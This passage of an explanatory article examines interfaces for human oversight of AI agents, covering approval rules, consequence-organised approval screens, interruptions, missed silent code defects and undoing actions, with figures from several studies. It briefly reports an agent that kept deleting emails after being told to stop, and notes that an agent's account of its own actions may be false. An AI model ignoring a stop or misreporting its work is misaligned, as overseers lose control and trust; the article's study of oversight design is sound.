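The simulation involved no real money or data, and the study took about 11 minutes, too short to test for fatigue that builds up over weeks. Later participants all joined the policy group, but leaving them out gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported high control, another case in which people's impressions of an interface were a poor guide to how well it protected them.

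A narrower rule might settle more decisions. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose allowing messages to that recipient while still asking about new recipients. The user would confirm the rule, which partly answers the worry about treating approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

Rules also depend on software that recognises which actions they cover. In a separate test of Yan's classifier, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%.

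### Answering the agent's questions

An agent can stop by itself to ask for information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

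These figures don't measure whether the questions were worth the user's time, which depends on the comparison of costs and errors described earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

An answer to an agent's question can also affect many later steps. If the agent asks the loan officer whether to include all the columns in the spreadsheet, "yes" may be right if the file stays in the bank but wrong if it goes to the valuer. The question should therefore state what the agent plans to do with the answer. When the officer asks the agent what it has done, its reply may be false, so the interface should answer from a log that the software records separately.

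### Showing the history behind a request

A complete log contains evidence of earlier steps, but the overseer still has to find the relevant entries and connect them. Hossain and colleagues tested whether arranging the same facts better would help. Their approval screen shows the user's original restriction in quotation, the exact action awaiting approval, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. The loan officer might read that the agent built the spreadsheet from full applicant files and would now send it to the valuer. She can open the log entries behind that statement, but the screen doesn't show whether the action breaks her rule.

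Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 960 decisions in total. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
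| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Comparing the last two rows tests the new arrangement, and the result is uncertain. After adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests (interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more) and 1.7 points fewer legitimate requests (interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more). They were also about five seconds faster, with an interval that narrowly excludes zero.

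People given more information refused more requests, both harmful and legitimate, so part of the fall in harmful approvals could be general suspicion. The sensitivity measure from the discussion of flags, *d′*, separates that suspicion from the ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. It works out at about 1.3 for the short description, 1.6 for the log and 1.8 for the consequence screen, so on these figures that ability also improved.

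Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, a far higher share than most overseers will see. If only 10 in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates held, switching from the log to the consequence screen would stop about one more harmful action and block about 16 more legitimate ones. The switch would be worthwhile if the harmful action would expose applicants' salaries, but not if it would only misname a folder.

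The consequence screen showed no advantage when harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. The experiment also assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89% of 120 violations, so the overseer would not see some consequences. When the software blocked actions itself, one agent caused a harmful effect in 5.0% of attempts, down from 43.3%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

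Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raised their false confidence. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted permanent logs, but 42% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

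### Interrupting with a correction

An interruption lets the overseer stop the agent midway and tell it why. "Leave out the salaries" is more useful to the agent than a refusal, which gives no reason. Salerno and colleagues describe a user who refused several requests, then saw the agent continue in another way and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. They recommend separate responses for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The officer could then stop the agent from sending this spreadsheet and also forbid it to send salaries in any form.

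A stop also has to work when the agent ignores a typed instruction. Yan cites a news report about a safety researcher whose agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. The software that runs the agent should therefore enforce the stop.

Anthropic's study found that more experienced users of Claude Code gave it full automatic approval more often but also interrupted it more. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

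Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the study recorded users' behaviour without establishing which turns needed an interruption, so it can't measure how accurate their oversight was. If 10 turns in 100 go wrong, a user who interrupts nine may have caught nine errors or stopped nine turns that were going well. The study also can't count harmful actions that nobody noticed.

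The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the conversations. Nearly all the use was for programming, where people can test the result more easily than in law, medicine or finance.

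Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures at least include a measure of results, but they don't show that people had become better at deciding when to step in, because a better agent would both succeed more often and need less help.

The company also advises governments against requiring approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data can't show whether such a rule would make agents safer, because they don't compare the harm under different approval rules. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in the answer.

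### Checking without finding the error

To measure what such usage data leave out, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

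Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most participants looked beyond the supplied checks, but many of their efforts could not have revealed the defect.

| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
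| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by editing the code directly. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work. Checks based on the requirements were more useful. In a billing task, for instance, a participant could enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero.

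Participants rarely realised they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which a silent defect went unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An interface that asked overseers how sure they were would have given little warning of these defects.

Skill in Python was associated with fixing more silent defects, but experience with agents was not. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. This is another reason not to assume that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often because their judgement is better.

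Feedback may help people fix silent defects. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of these defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they found the defect more often when they checked. Practice could also explain the gain, since everyone got the feedback and there was no comparison group without it.

A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces show which requirements the existing checks have not tested, but they have not yet tried this.

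### Undoing an action

If an overseer can reverse an action, she doesn't always need to approve it beforehand. Suppose an agent takes 100 reversible actions, two of them wrong. If she approves each one in ten seconds, she spends about 17 minutes. If she lets them all run and takes three minutes to undo each mistake, she spends six minutes, provided she notices both. The experiment with silent defects shows that it is doubtful she would.

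Practitioners already consider whether they can undo an action. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, and that irreversible actions carry stronger warnings or require an extra confirmation. Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions. The action would go ahead unless the user cancelled it, and the user could still undo it afterwards. The experiment did not include this design.

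Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review each one carefully. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in its sample, although some may have been simulations.

An action can become harder to undo as the agent continues. The loan officer can delete the spreadsheet while it is still inside the bank, but once the agent has sent it to the valuer, deleting it leaves the valuer's copy untouched. The agent may also have used a wrong figure from the spreadsheet in letters to several applicants. Before she undoes an action, the interface should list the later actions that depended on it and mark those she will have to correct herself.
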